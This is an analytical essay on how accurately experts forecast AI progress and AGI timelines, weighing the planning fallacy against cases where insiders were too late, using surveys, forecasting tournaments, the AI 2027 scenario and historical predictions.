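Researchers who use AI every day may no longer think their own work is safe from automation. Over half of the Anthropic staff whom Sacher and colleagues surveyed expected AI to be able to do most of their work by 2030, though their stake in AI may have influenced their answers.

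### What happened to the slow subfields

Language processing is the clearest test of Hanson's method. If progress continued at a constant rate, Cardie's answer implied human-level ability in 2093 and Kautz's in 2196. Within ten years of Cardie's answer, language models could translate between major languages, write a passable school essay and answer open-ended questions. They still make mistakes that a careful person would not, but they match ordinary people on most of the tasks the field was working on in 1993. Both dates were at least several decades too late.

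Cardie may still have described the previous twenty years correctly. The error was assuming that the next twenty would be like them, and Kautz had already noticed the pace picking up. Researchers who forecast specific tasks did better than this extrapolation. In 2016, the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of writing a good history essay within seven years, and the same chance of translating as well as an untrained bilingual person by then.

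Other low estimates of progress have held up better. Husfeldt said in 2017 that AI had come less than 0.5% of the way towards explanations that people can understand. In the 2023 survey, 61% of researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

Robotics also progressed more slowly than the survey respondents expected, though not necessarily as slowly as Dollar's and Legault's answers implied. In 2016, the median respondent gave robots a 50% chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within five and a half years. In 2023, researchers still predicted that this would probably become feasible within ten years.

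Extrapolating from the median subfield assumes that subfields advance separately. Language models invalidated that assumption, because researchers now use the same kind of system to write code, describe images and prove theorems, which were largely separate specialties in 2012. If one method can advance many subfields at once, the progress an experienced researcher has seen in her own area may be a poor guide to when that area will reach human level.

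## Why people close to the work are sometimes late

In a speech in Paris in 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. The planning fallacy should have led them to name too early a date for their own work, but in 1901 they had no plan that seemed likely to succeed. Their latest glider had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, and they did not know why.

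Insiders can be late because they see the obstacles in front of them, as Wright did. They can also overlook methods other than their own, forget that their field may soon have far more money and people than their own team has, or disbelieve other people's reports.

### Seeing the obstacles

The sociologist Harry Collins spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. The people who built the detectors knew how much each result depended on judgment, such as deciding which signals were noise. People further away saw little beyond the published conclusion. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins summed this up as "distance lends enchantment", meaning that a finding seems more certain to people further from the scientists producing it.

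Donald MacKenzie, another sociologist, found a more complicated pattern when he studied nuclear missile guidance systems for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). He described three groups.

| Group | Example from missile guidance | Doubt about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People who produce the technology | Engineers who design and test guidance systems | Considerable |
| People committed to the technology who do not produce it | Managers and officials in the missile programme | Low |
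| People who distrust the programme or support a rival | Advocates of bomber aircraft | High |

MacKenzie proposed that people at a middle distance from the work doubt it least, and he called this dip in doubt the certainty trough. In AI, this would make executives and investors the most confident, and the people who train the models more doubtful. Field and colleagues' interviews don't fit this pattern well, since most of the current employees of leading companies they interviewed saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research. MacKenzie also sketched the trough from his interviews and did not measure anyone's certainty.

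Forecasters with more doubts do not always give later dates. An engineer who can list eight unsolved problems might give a wide range of dates with the same midpoint as everyone else's. Her forecast will be too late if she adds time for all eight when other teams are about to solve three of them and a new method will make two more irrelevant.

In the 1990s, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen did fieldwork among climate modellers at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research and found evidence against MacKenzie's pattern, in which producers have the most doubts. Some modellers knew their models' faults better than other people in the field, but she reports in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) that others talked about a model's results as if they were observations of the real climate. Meteorologists who worked with weather data were often more critical.

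Lahsen thought modellers had reasons to overlook faults in their models. They had spent years on the models, their careers depended on them, and they had to defend them in a political argument about climate change. A climate model is also too large for one person to know in detail. Someone who writes the code for clouds has to trust the code for oceans, so she is a producer of one part and a user of the rest. The same is true of a researcher at an AI company who designs one stage of training for a model that hundreds of colleagues helped to build.

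The students in Buehler and colleagues' tutorial experiment were also more confident than the observers, but they all knew how to finish the tutorial, whereas Collins's physicists could not be sure that their detectors worked at all. Being close to the work may therefore make people's forecasts too early when they can see how to finish and too late when they can't, although nobody seems to have tested this directly.

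### Overlooking a rival method

For decades, no program could play the board game Go as well as a strong professional. Rémi Coulom, a French programmer, did as much as anyone to improve Go programs. In 2006 he introduced Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program judges a move by playing many partly random games from the resulting position and concentrating on the moves that do well.

In March 2014 Coulom's Go program, Crazy Stone, beat the professional Norimoto Yoda with a head start of four stones, the same head start it had needed to beat another professional a year earlier. In a Wired article published that May, Coulom estimated that a program might beat a top professional on equal terms in about ten years, though he said he did not like making predictions.

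Feng-hsiung Hsu had made a similar forecast in 2007, writing in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that engineers could build a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years. He had designed the chips for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but he was less involved in Go.

AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

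| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | October 2007 | Up to 10 years | 8 years 5 months | 0.84 |
| Coulom | May 2014 | About 10 years | 1 year 10 months | 0.18 |

Hsu predicted a more accurate date but expected the wrong method. He thought a faster version of Deep Blue's approach, examining enormous numbers of positions, would work. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. It combined Coulom's tree search with neural networks, trained on human games and on games against itself, that suggested moves and judged positions.

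Coulom had therefore invented part of the winning method, but he did not foresee the use of neural networks, which had recently transformed image recognition. The first papers to report strong results from predicting Go moves with such networks came out in December 2014, seven months after the Wired article. An estimate based on how quickly tree search was improving could not have accounted for neural networks.

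The comparison is weak evidence that people further from Go were better judges of it. Both men forecast ten years. Hsu's forecast was more accurate mainly because he made it seven years earlier, and anyone who repeats that forecast every year will eventually be right.

### Underestimating the field's money and numbers

Crazy Stone was largely one person's work. DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo had 20 authors, and the version that beat the European champion in October 2015 ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Even on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, including Crazy Stone. A programmer who bases his forecast on what he can do with his own budget will predict too late a date if a large company takes up the same problem.

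In a 2015 survey of 163 wind-power specialists, the typical respondent expected the cost of electricity from new wind farms to fall by 24% to 30% by 2030, depending on the type of farm, and by 35% to 41% by 2050. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) reports that costs fell much faster over the next five years than the specialists had expected. The 140 specialists in the researchers' 2020 survey forecast costs for 2050 that were about half of what the 2015 group had forecast.

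One possible reason is that people close to the work underestimate how much of a technology will be built. The cost of many technologies falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. Suppose this percentage is 20%, and an engineer expects total production to double once in the next ten years. She will forecast a cost of 80% of today's. If governments subsidise the technology and total production doubles three times, the cost will be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51% of today's. Her forecast would be too high even if she were right about how much engineers learn from each doubling.

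*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares specialists' earlier forecasts for several energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. It also tests what simple statistical models would have predicted from the data available at the time. The models' ranges were more likely than the specialists' ranges to include the actual cost. Both the specialists and the models underestimated progress in almost every technology, and the researchers attribute this to policies and market changes across the energy industry.

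The models had no obstacles in view and no favourite method, but their forecasts were still late, so closeness to the work cannot be the only reason the specialists were late. Meng and colleagues did not ask non-specialists to forecast the same costs, so it is not known whether outsiders would have done better.

These results are compatible with Flyvbjerg's finding that big construction projects usually cost more than planned. A company can go over budget on one wind farm in a year when the average cost of wind power falls faster than its engineers expected.

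### Disbelieving other people's reports

After their first flights, the Wright brothers flew mostly near their home in Ohio and refused to demonstrate the aeroplane to buyers who had not signed a contract. Ernest Archdeacon, who helped found the Aéro-Club de France and paid for French attempts to fly, dismissed the reports of their success and said that France would give the first public demonstration of powered flight. After Wilbur Wright flew in front of a crowd near Le Mans in August 1908, Archdeacon publicly admitted that he had done the brothers an injustice.

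Archdeacon's doubts were reasonable at first, since other inventors had made false claims and the Wrights were secretive. But he also belonged to MacKenzie's third group, the supporters of a rival. They may demand more evidence of someone else's success than of their own.

AI researchers face a similar problem when a company announces a result without publishing the details. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians have solved one of these seven famous problems. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%.

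According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, forecasters who gave a high chance most often mentioned a January 2025 claim by the head of Google DeepMind. He said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as the one about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Forecasters who gave a low chance generally did not mention the claim, and a few dismissed it as a corporate pronouncement.

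In September 2026 a rival company, OpenAI, made its own claim about Navier–Stokes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). If mathematicians conclude that AI has solved the prize problem, the experts who gave this a low chance were too pessimistic.

Some panellists also discounted the dates that heads of AI companies gave, citing Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code and Musk's promises about self-driving cars. This is a sensible use of the outside view, but a company's record of missed dates is weaker evidence about a result it says it has already achieved.

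### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Unlike these cases, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared people closer to and further from the work on the same large set of questions. Between June and October 2022, 169 people answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these subjects. Others were superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events but usually had no special knowledge of AI.

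By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group assigned to the AI results that occurred. MATH is a set of competition problems for school students, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
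|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On these questions, both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts, who were closer to AI, were less surprised. The four results in the table are not independent, because they all came from rapid improvement in language models. Someone who underestimated that improvement in 2022 would have been wrong about all four.

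The questions about green technology had the opposite outcome. The median climate expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The climate experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

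In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. The experts may have leaned towards optimism about their own subject, as the self-selection explanation would predict. Their forecasts about AI may have been more accurate because AI advanced quickly, not because they knew more.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that continued the recent trend, though many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

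Other evidence on superforecasters and AI experts is harder to interpret. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest between 2021 and 2023 to predict scores on MATH and similar tests. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers improved by the second year, while the superforecasters continued to expect too little. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports instead that experts were further off than forecasters, but supports this with Steinhardt's remark that progress was faster than forecasters expected, which does not compare the two groups.

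The tournament also asked when AGI would arrive, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the judge. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%. If he does say so, that would count more heavily against the superforecasters, but if he doesn't, the two groups' forecasts would score almost the same.

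### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger panel in 2025. It puts the same questions to 339 experts, to a group of superforecasters and to members of the public. In the first three surveys, 68 forecasts were clearly connected to the pace of AI progress. The public expected significantly less progress than the experts on 71% of these and more on 21%. Superforecasters agreed with the experts on 69%, expected less on 26% and expected more on 4%.

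These figures show only who expects more. In three cases, later results help to show who was right.

The first is FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems. In 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 75% of the problems in its first three tiers by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier in September 2026. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had corrected many faulty problems in June, so the test has changed since the forecasts. Even so, both groups' forecasts were almost certainly about four years too late, and the public's was further off.

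The second is LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of its hardest problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

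A reader of that report pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them, so the new model added two problems to what AI systems could already do. The experts were late, but the jump from 14% to 33% makes their error look larger than it was.

The third comes from METR, which estimates the longest task an AI system can usually complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that a system could complete 80% of the time. The table also includes two unresolved questions on which the groups disagreed.

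| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when the longest task reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of new US drugs in 2040 that come from AI-discovered drugs | 25% | 45% | 15% |

The longest task was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was more than the public expected for the whole year, and the Forecasting Research Institute notes that more than seven months remained.

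The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimates that this measure doubles about every 4.2 months. At that rate it would go from 3.1 to 8 hours in just under six months, by late 2026. If it does, the superforecasters will have been late by about two years, the experts by about four and the public by more than ten. On this question, the experts would be further off than the superforecasters despite being closer to the work.

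### When the panel expects AGI

The panel's 2026 AGI question had a demanding definition. The system must be on sale, beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The institute asked for the chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and for the year this would happen.

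The median expert put the chance at 80%. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so the year is about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

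AI Impacts' 2024 respondents gave a 50% date of 2042 for HLMI, 15 years earlier, although HLMI includes physical work. The question may explain some of the gap, because people could build AGI several years before a company sells it at an acceptable price and most of a panel agrees that it qualifies. Panellists may also find it easier to be honest about what other people will think, a point raised in the discussion of *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. That could help academics who fear that an early AGI date would sound foolish.

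The superforecasters' later dates in 2022 and slightly earlier ones in 2026 came from different definitions and different people, so they don't show that individuals changed their minds. The institute did find such changes when it asked the same people in 2025 and again in 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale that runs up to 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

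The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed about half of the gap between them. The experts may have moved less because they already knew about much of the progress that surprised the superforecasters, or because they are slower to abandon a view they have held for years. Once more of the panel's questions have answers, the results can separate these explanations, because the experts will turn out to be more accurate if they were right to move less.

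### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led the Tesla team that taught its cars to interpret camera images, expects AGI later than the heads of the leading companies do. In October 2025 he told Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He thought it would be more accurate to speak of a decade of AI agents than to call 2025 the year of agents, as many people were doing.

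Karpathy's main argument was a list of obstacles. Agents could not keep learning after training, were poor at using a computer, and made reasoning mistakes that a capable employee would not make. He thought these problems were solvable but difficult. He said that after about fifteen years in AI, a decade felt right to him. He did not estimate a time for each obstacle and add them up.

He had also just written nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines for training a small chatbot. He found coding agents little help with it, because they misunderstood code that differed from the common examples and added parts he did not want. Someone using agents to build ordinary websites at the time might have been more impressed.

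Karpathy's experience at Tesla gave him an outside view. A self-driving car that works 90% of the time makes a good demonstration, but he said that each further step, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. His team managed two or three of these steps in five years. Patel suggested that driving might be a poor comparison because mistakes can kill people. Karpathy replied that mistakes in important software can also do serious harm, for example by exposing the personal data of millions of people.

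Cars are only one reference class. In the Go forecasts and the tournament's AI questions, the people who expected slow progress were wrong, so a forecast based on those cases would give an earlier date. Forecasters also disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, argued that agents able to do AI research would shorten the time needed for everything else. Karpathy expects a more gradual change because programmers have been automating parts of their work for decades, with compilers and better editing tools, without a sudden jump.

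Musk responded to the interview by challenging Karpathy to a programming contest against Grok 5, a model that Musk's company xAI was developing. Karpathy declined and said he would rather work with the model than compete with it. He also wrote that his timelines for AGI were five to ten times more pessimistic than those he heard at AI parties in San Francisco, but optimistic compared with those of people who deny that AI is progressing. He considered ten years a short time to wait for AGI.

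Within three months he had changed his mind about coding agents. In December 2025 he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In January 2026 he reported that he had written about 80% of his code by hand in November, with some autocomplete, and that by December agents were writing about 80% of it. He called this the biggest change in how he worked in about two decades of programming. The agents still made mistakes, such as acting on wrong assumptions without checking them and writing needlessly complicated code. Neither post gave a new date for AGI.

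Computer use, another obstacle on his list, was also improving. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% when forecasters were surveyed to 72.6% by the end of 2025. The forecasters had expected 60%. By Karpathy's argument about reliability, this is less impressive than it looks, because a system that fails more than a quarter of simple tasks has not yet reached the 90% success rate of a good demonstration.

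Nobody can score Karpathy's estimate yet, and progress on two of his obstacles does not show how long the others will take. The result will also depend on the definition of AGI. Karpathy said that he uses OpenAI's original one, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, and that people now often leave out physical work. If a system met only the easier definition in 2030, people who leave out physical work would think his estimate was five years too late, while people who include it would still be waiting for AGI.

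## The argument for discounting researchers' dates, premise by premise

People who think AI researchers expect AGI too soon often have the planning fallacy in mind. Their full argument has four premises.

1. Researchers get their AGI dates by taking the inside view.
2. People who take the inside view of their own work name dates that are too early, by a fairly regular amount.
3. AGI is the researchers' own work in the sense that matters for the planning fallacy.
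4. Nothing pushes the dates in the other direction, and the forecasters have not already corrected them.

If all four premises are true, anyone who uses the dates should move them later. The dates may still be too early if one premise is false, but for another reason, such as self-selection.

### Plans and trend lines

Many people who forecast AGI extrapolate a trend rather than start from a plan. They choose a measure of AI progress, work out how fast it has been growing and calculate when it will reach some level. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, works this way. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it.

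The simplest version of their method starts from the uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo thought that the uplift at AI companies was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19.

doublings needed = log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25

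time needed = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028.

The planning fallacy does not affect the calculation directly, because the calculation contains no list of steps that could go wrong. But optimism can still influence the forecaster's choice of the three numbers. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from METR's second trial of AI coding tools, as roughly the lowest plausible uplift. If the calculation starts from that figure, the amount above 1 has to double almost nine times, and the answer becomes spring 2030.

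In a footnote to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the three forecasters accept that they may have subconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple calculation before he chose some of his numbers. Kokotajlo became more confident after getting similar dates from company revenue and from METR's measure of task length, but he had chosen the numbers for all three methods himself.

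The first premise fits some researchers better than others. Most of the company staff whom Field and colleagues interviewed had something like a plan to picture. There is less reason to think that AI Impacts' survey respondents did, since the dates they gave when asked directly in 2016 matched an extrapolation of past progress in their subfields.

### An error without a fixed size

The direction of the error is much more consistent across the experiments than its size. In two studies by the same psychologists, students took 1.24 times as long as they predicted on a computer tutorial and 1.84 times as long on their schoolwork. For the dates that AI laboratories have set for their own work, the ratio of actual to predicted time varies far more, from about 0.25 to roughly 50.

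A critic can therefore accept that plans usually run late and still deny that anyone knows the right correction for AGI forecasts. The usual reply, that a rough correction is better than none, is true if the bias is large compared with the variation between cases. But in the tutorial experiment, the students whose predictions had almost no bias were no more accurate than the others.

Some of the error may be regular for a reason unrelated to optimism. Suppose that reaching AGI takes five steps in a row, and that each step has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. One year is the most likely duration for every step, so someone who writes a scenario by repeatedly asking what will probably happen next will forecast AGI in five years. But the chance that all five steps take one year is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and the median total is nine years. The forecaster has judged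 each step correctly, but her date is probably too early, with a typical overrun ratio of 1.8.

A forecaster who adds up steps could avoid this error by estimating the median for the whole sequence. Extending a trend line does not involve adding up steps, so this error gives no reason to move a date like Kokotajlo's May 2028.

### Whose work AGI is

Most people who answer AI Impacts' surveys are not trying to build AGI, so they are observers rather than doers.

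AGI can more reasonably be called a researcher's own work if she is employed at one of the few companies that might build it first. Even then, AGI could arrive nearly on time if most of those companies are late. Suppose five companies each expect to build AGI in three years. Each company's overrun ratio varies around a median of 1.64, the figure for the thesis students, and falls between 1.1 and 2.45 about two-thirds of the time. If the delays are unrelated, nearly every company will be late, but the quickest will typically have a ratio of about 1.04 and build AGI in about 3.1 years.

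In reality the delays are probably related. The leading companies train similar models on similar chips, so a flaw in the shared method would slow them all. If their delays were identical, the quickest company would be as late as the rest, and the field's ratio would be 1.64 too. The more similar the projects are, the more of the planning fallacy carries over from projects to the field. It probably carries over more now than it would have in 2012, when subfields used very different methods.

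### Forecasters who have already corrected

Some forecasters move their own dates later before publishing them. In April 2025, the median date for a "superhuman coder" in the model behind *AI 2027* was December 2028. This milestone is slightly more demanding than the automated coder. Lifland gave 2030 instead because he suspected the model had unnoticed flaws, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. His adjustment made the wait about 1.3 to 1.5 times as long, close to what someone might have added after reading the research on the planning fallacy. A reader who then made the same adjustment to his date would be correcting one error twice.

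Lifland lengthened his forecast again in August 2026, but by less, because he considered the new model better tested. Halstead thought the model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he reduced these to 60% and 80%.

Kokotajlo's correction is less obvious because he adjusted his assumptions before calculating a date. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 doubled about every two months. At that rate, the uplift would have reached 20 around September 2026. Kokotajlo assumed a lower uplift and slower growth, partly because he trusted other researchers' opinions, and arrived at May 2028.

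The fourth premise also requires that nothing make forecasts too late, and people close to AI have often predicted dates that were too late because they saw obstacles or overlooked other methods. METR's own staff are a recent example. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that most of the acceleration was due to AI.

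The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The new estimate may also be wrong, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

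Forecasters who update regularly have moved in both directions. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose own date was 2032, describes how the *AI 2027* forecasters drifted towards that date after publishing the scenario. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so because METR's measure of task length was doubling faster than he had thought and a new Anthropic model had impressed him. Someone who had pushed the late-2029 date back to allow for optimism would have moved it the opposite way from Kokotajlo, and nobody knows yet which of them would have been closer.

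These forecasts also leave out some delays on purpose. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a pause by companies or governments. A prediction of when a milestone will actually be reached has to allow for such pauses separately, and that allowance has nothing to do with the planning fallacy.

### How AI 2027 compares with events

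*AI 2027* was unusually easy to check because it was full of dated predictions about benchmarks, revenue and computing power. Kokotajlo describes a method in which a forecaster writes a detailed scenario of the future, waits, estimates how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, and then stretches or shortens the rest to match.

Lifland and Kokotajlo first did this in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. A pace of 100% means that events are on schedule, and dividing 1 by the pace gives an overrun ratio. At 75% of the predicted pace, for example, an event the scenario placed three years after its publication would take four.

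| Date of the assessment | Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% | 1.54 |
| July 2026 | About 75% | 1.33 |
| August 2026 | 70–90% | 1.11–1.43 |
| November 2026 (AI-driven acceleration only) | Five months ahead | About 0.8 |

The percentages average very different kinds of predictions. In the scenario, the best system scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the scenario. The percentages also depend on the averaging method. In the February grading, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raised the pace from about 65% to 75%.

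One of the largest uncertainties came from the forecasters' mistake. METR's measure of task length was growing at 66% of the pace shown in a graph published with *AI 2027*, but that graph contained an error. The measure was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasters' model. Other grades have changed quickly. One of the graders said that valuation had gone from 44% of the predicted pace to about on trend within a few months, in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts.

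Even a reliable ratio of 1.33 would not mean that the forecasters were a third too optimistic, because the scenario was faster than most of them expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the co-author Scott Alexander, described it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events had about an 80% chance of going more slowly. On that description, a pace of 75% is the kind of result they thought likely.

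The November figure comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They used METR's assessment to calculate that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a level that the scenario reached five months later. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would reach that level by November. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI.

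They published this five days after METR's assessment and warned that their modelling might contain errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz moved his dates earlier but still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He also argues that past predictive failures are not what matters, but a forecaster's past errors, early and late, are the best available evidence of how far to trust the next forecast, especially one that has just moved sharply.

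### How far the ratios move a date

Suppose someone who accepts all four premises hears in November 2026 that AGI is five years away. The table shows that forecast adjusted by the overrun ratios from the studies of finished work and by the *AI 2027* ratio at 75% of the predicted pace.

| Source of the ratio | Overrun ratio | Corrected wait (years) | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software schedules | 1.20–1.25 | 6.0–6.3 | Late 2032 to early 2033 |
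| Students' computer tutorial | 1.24 | 6.2 | Early 2033 |
| *AI 2027*, at 75% of its pace | 1.33 | 6.7 | Mid-2033 |
| Students' theses | 1.64 | 8.2 | Early 2035 |
| Students' weekly tasks | 1.84 | 9.2 | Early 2036 |

The experiments give a range of about six to nine years. Moving the date from 2031 to 2050, when the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI, would require a ratio of nearly five. The planning fallacy, as psychologists have measured it, is therefore too small to explain why some people expect AGI in five years and others around mid-century. They must also disagree about something else, such as how many discoveries are still needed or what counts as AGI.

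Multiplying the wait by a ratio moves distant dates further than near ones. The same range of ratios adds one to four years to a five-year forecast, but four to 15 years to the 18-year wait in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. But the case for correcting that survey is weaker, because most of its respondents are not building AGI.

The table gives the forecast as a single figure, five years, although a careful forecast is a range. In August, Lifland's median date for an automated coder was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Multiplying the time to each of his dates by 1.64 would shift a range that already includes very long delays. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the same milestone would arrive after April 2030, so allowing for unexpected delays would change his forecast more.

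Kokotajlo has some claim to the smaller correction that Flyvbjerg allows estimators with good track records. Alexander later judged Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, "What 2026 Looks Like", a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. Alexander was his co-author by then, so an independent grading would be more convincing.

### Forecasts still waiting for their event

The ratios in the table come mostly from finished projects. Suppose ten teams each expect to take one year, and six of them finish after 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 years while four give up. The median ratio among the finished projects is 1.5. If we count the abandoned projects as taking longer than any finished one, the median for all ten is 1.9. The thesis students' ratio of 1.64 is too low for the same reason.

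AGI forecasts have the same problem, but worse, because nobody has built AGI yet. The best-known example is a prediction by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work that a man can do. People usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), a review of old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. Counting from either date, the wait has been more than three times as long as Simon predicted.

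The table gives the ratios as of 2026 for four early forecasts that Muehlhauser collected. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked on codebreaking, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. The table counts Minsky's "generation" as 30 years.

| Forecast | What it predicted | Expected wait (years) | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
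| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a person can | 20 | 3.3 |
| Good, 1962 | Machines cause an explosion in science by 1978 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of AI substantially solved within a generation | 30 | 2.0 |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine around 1994 | 24 | 2.3 |

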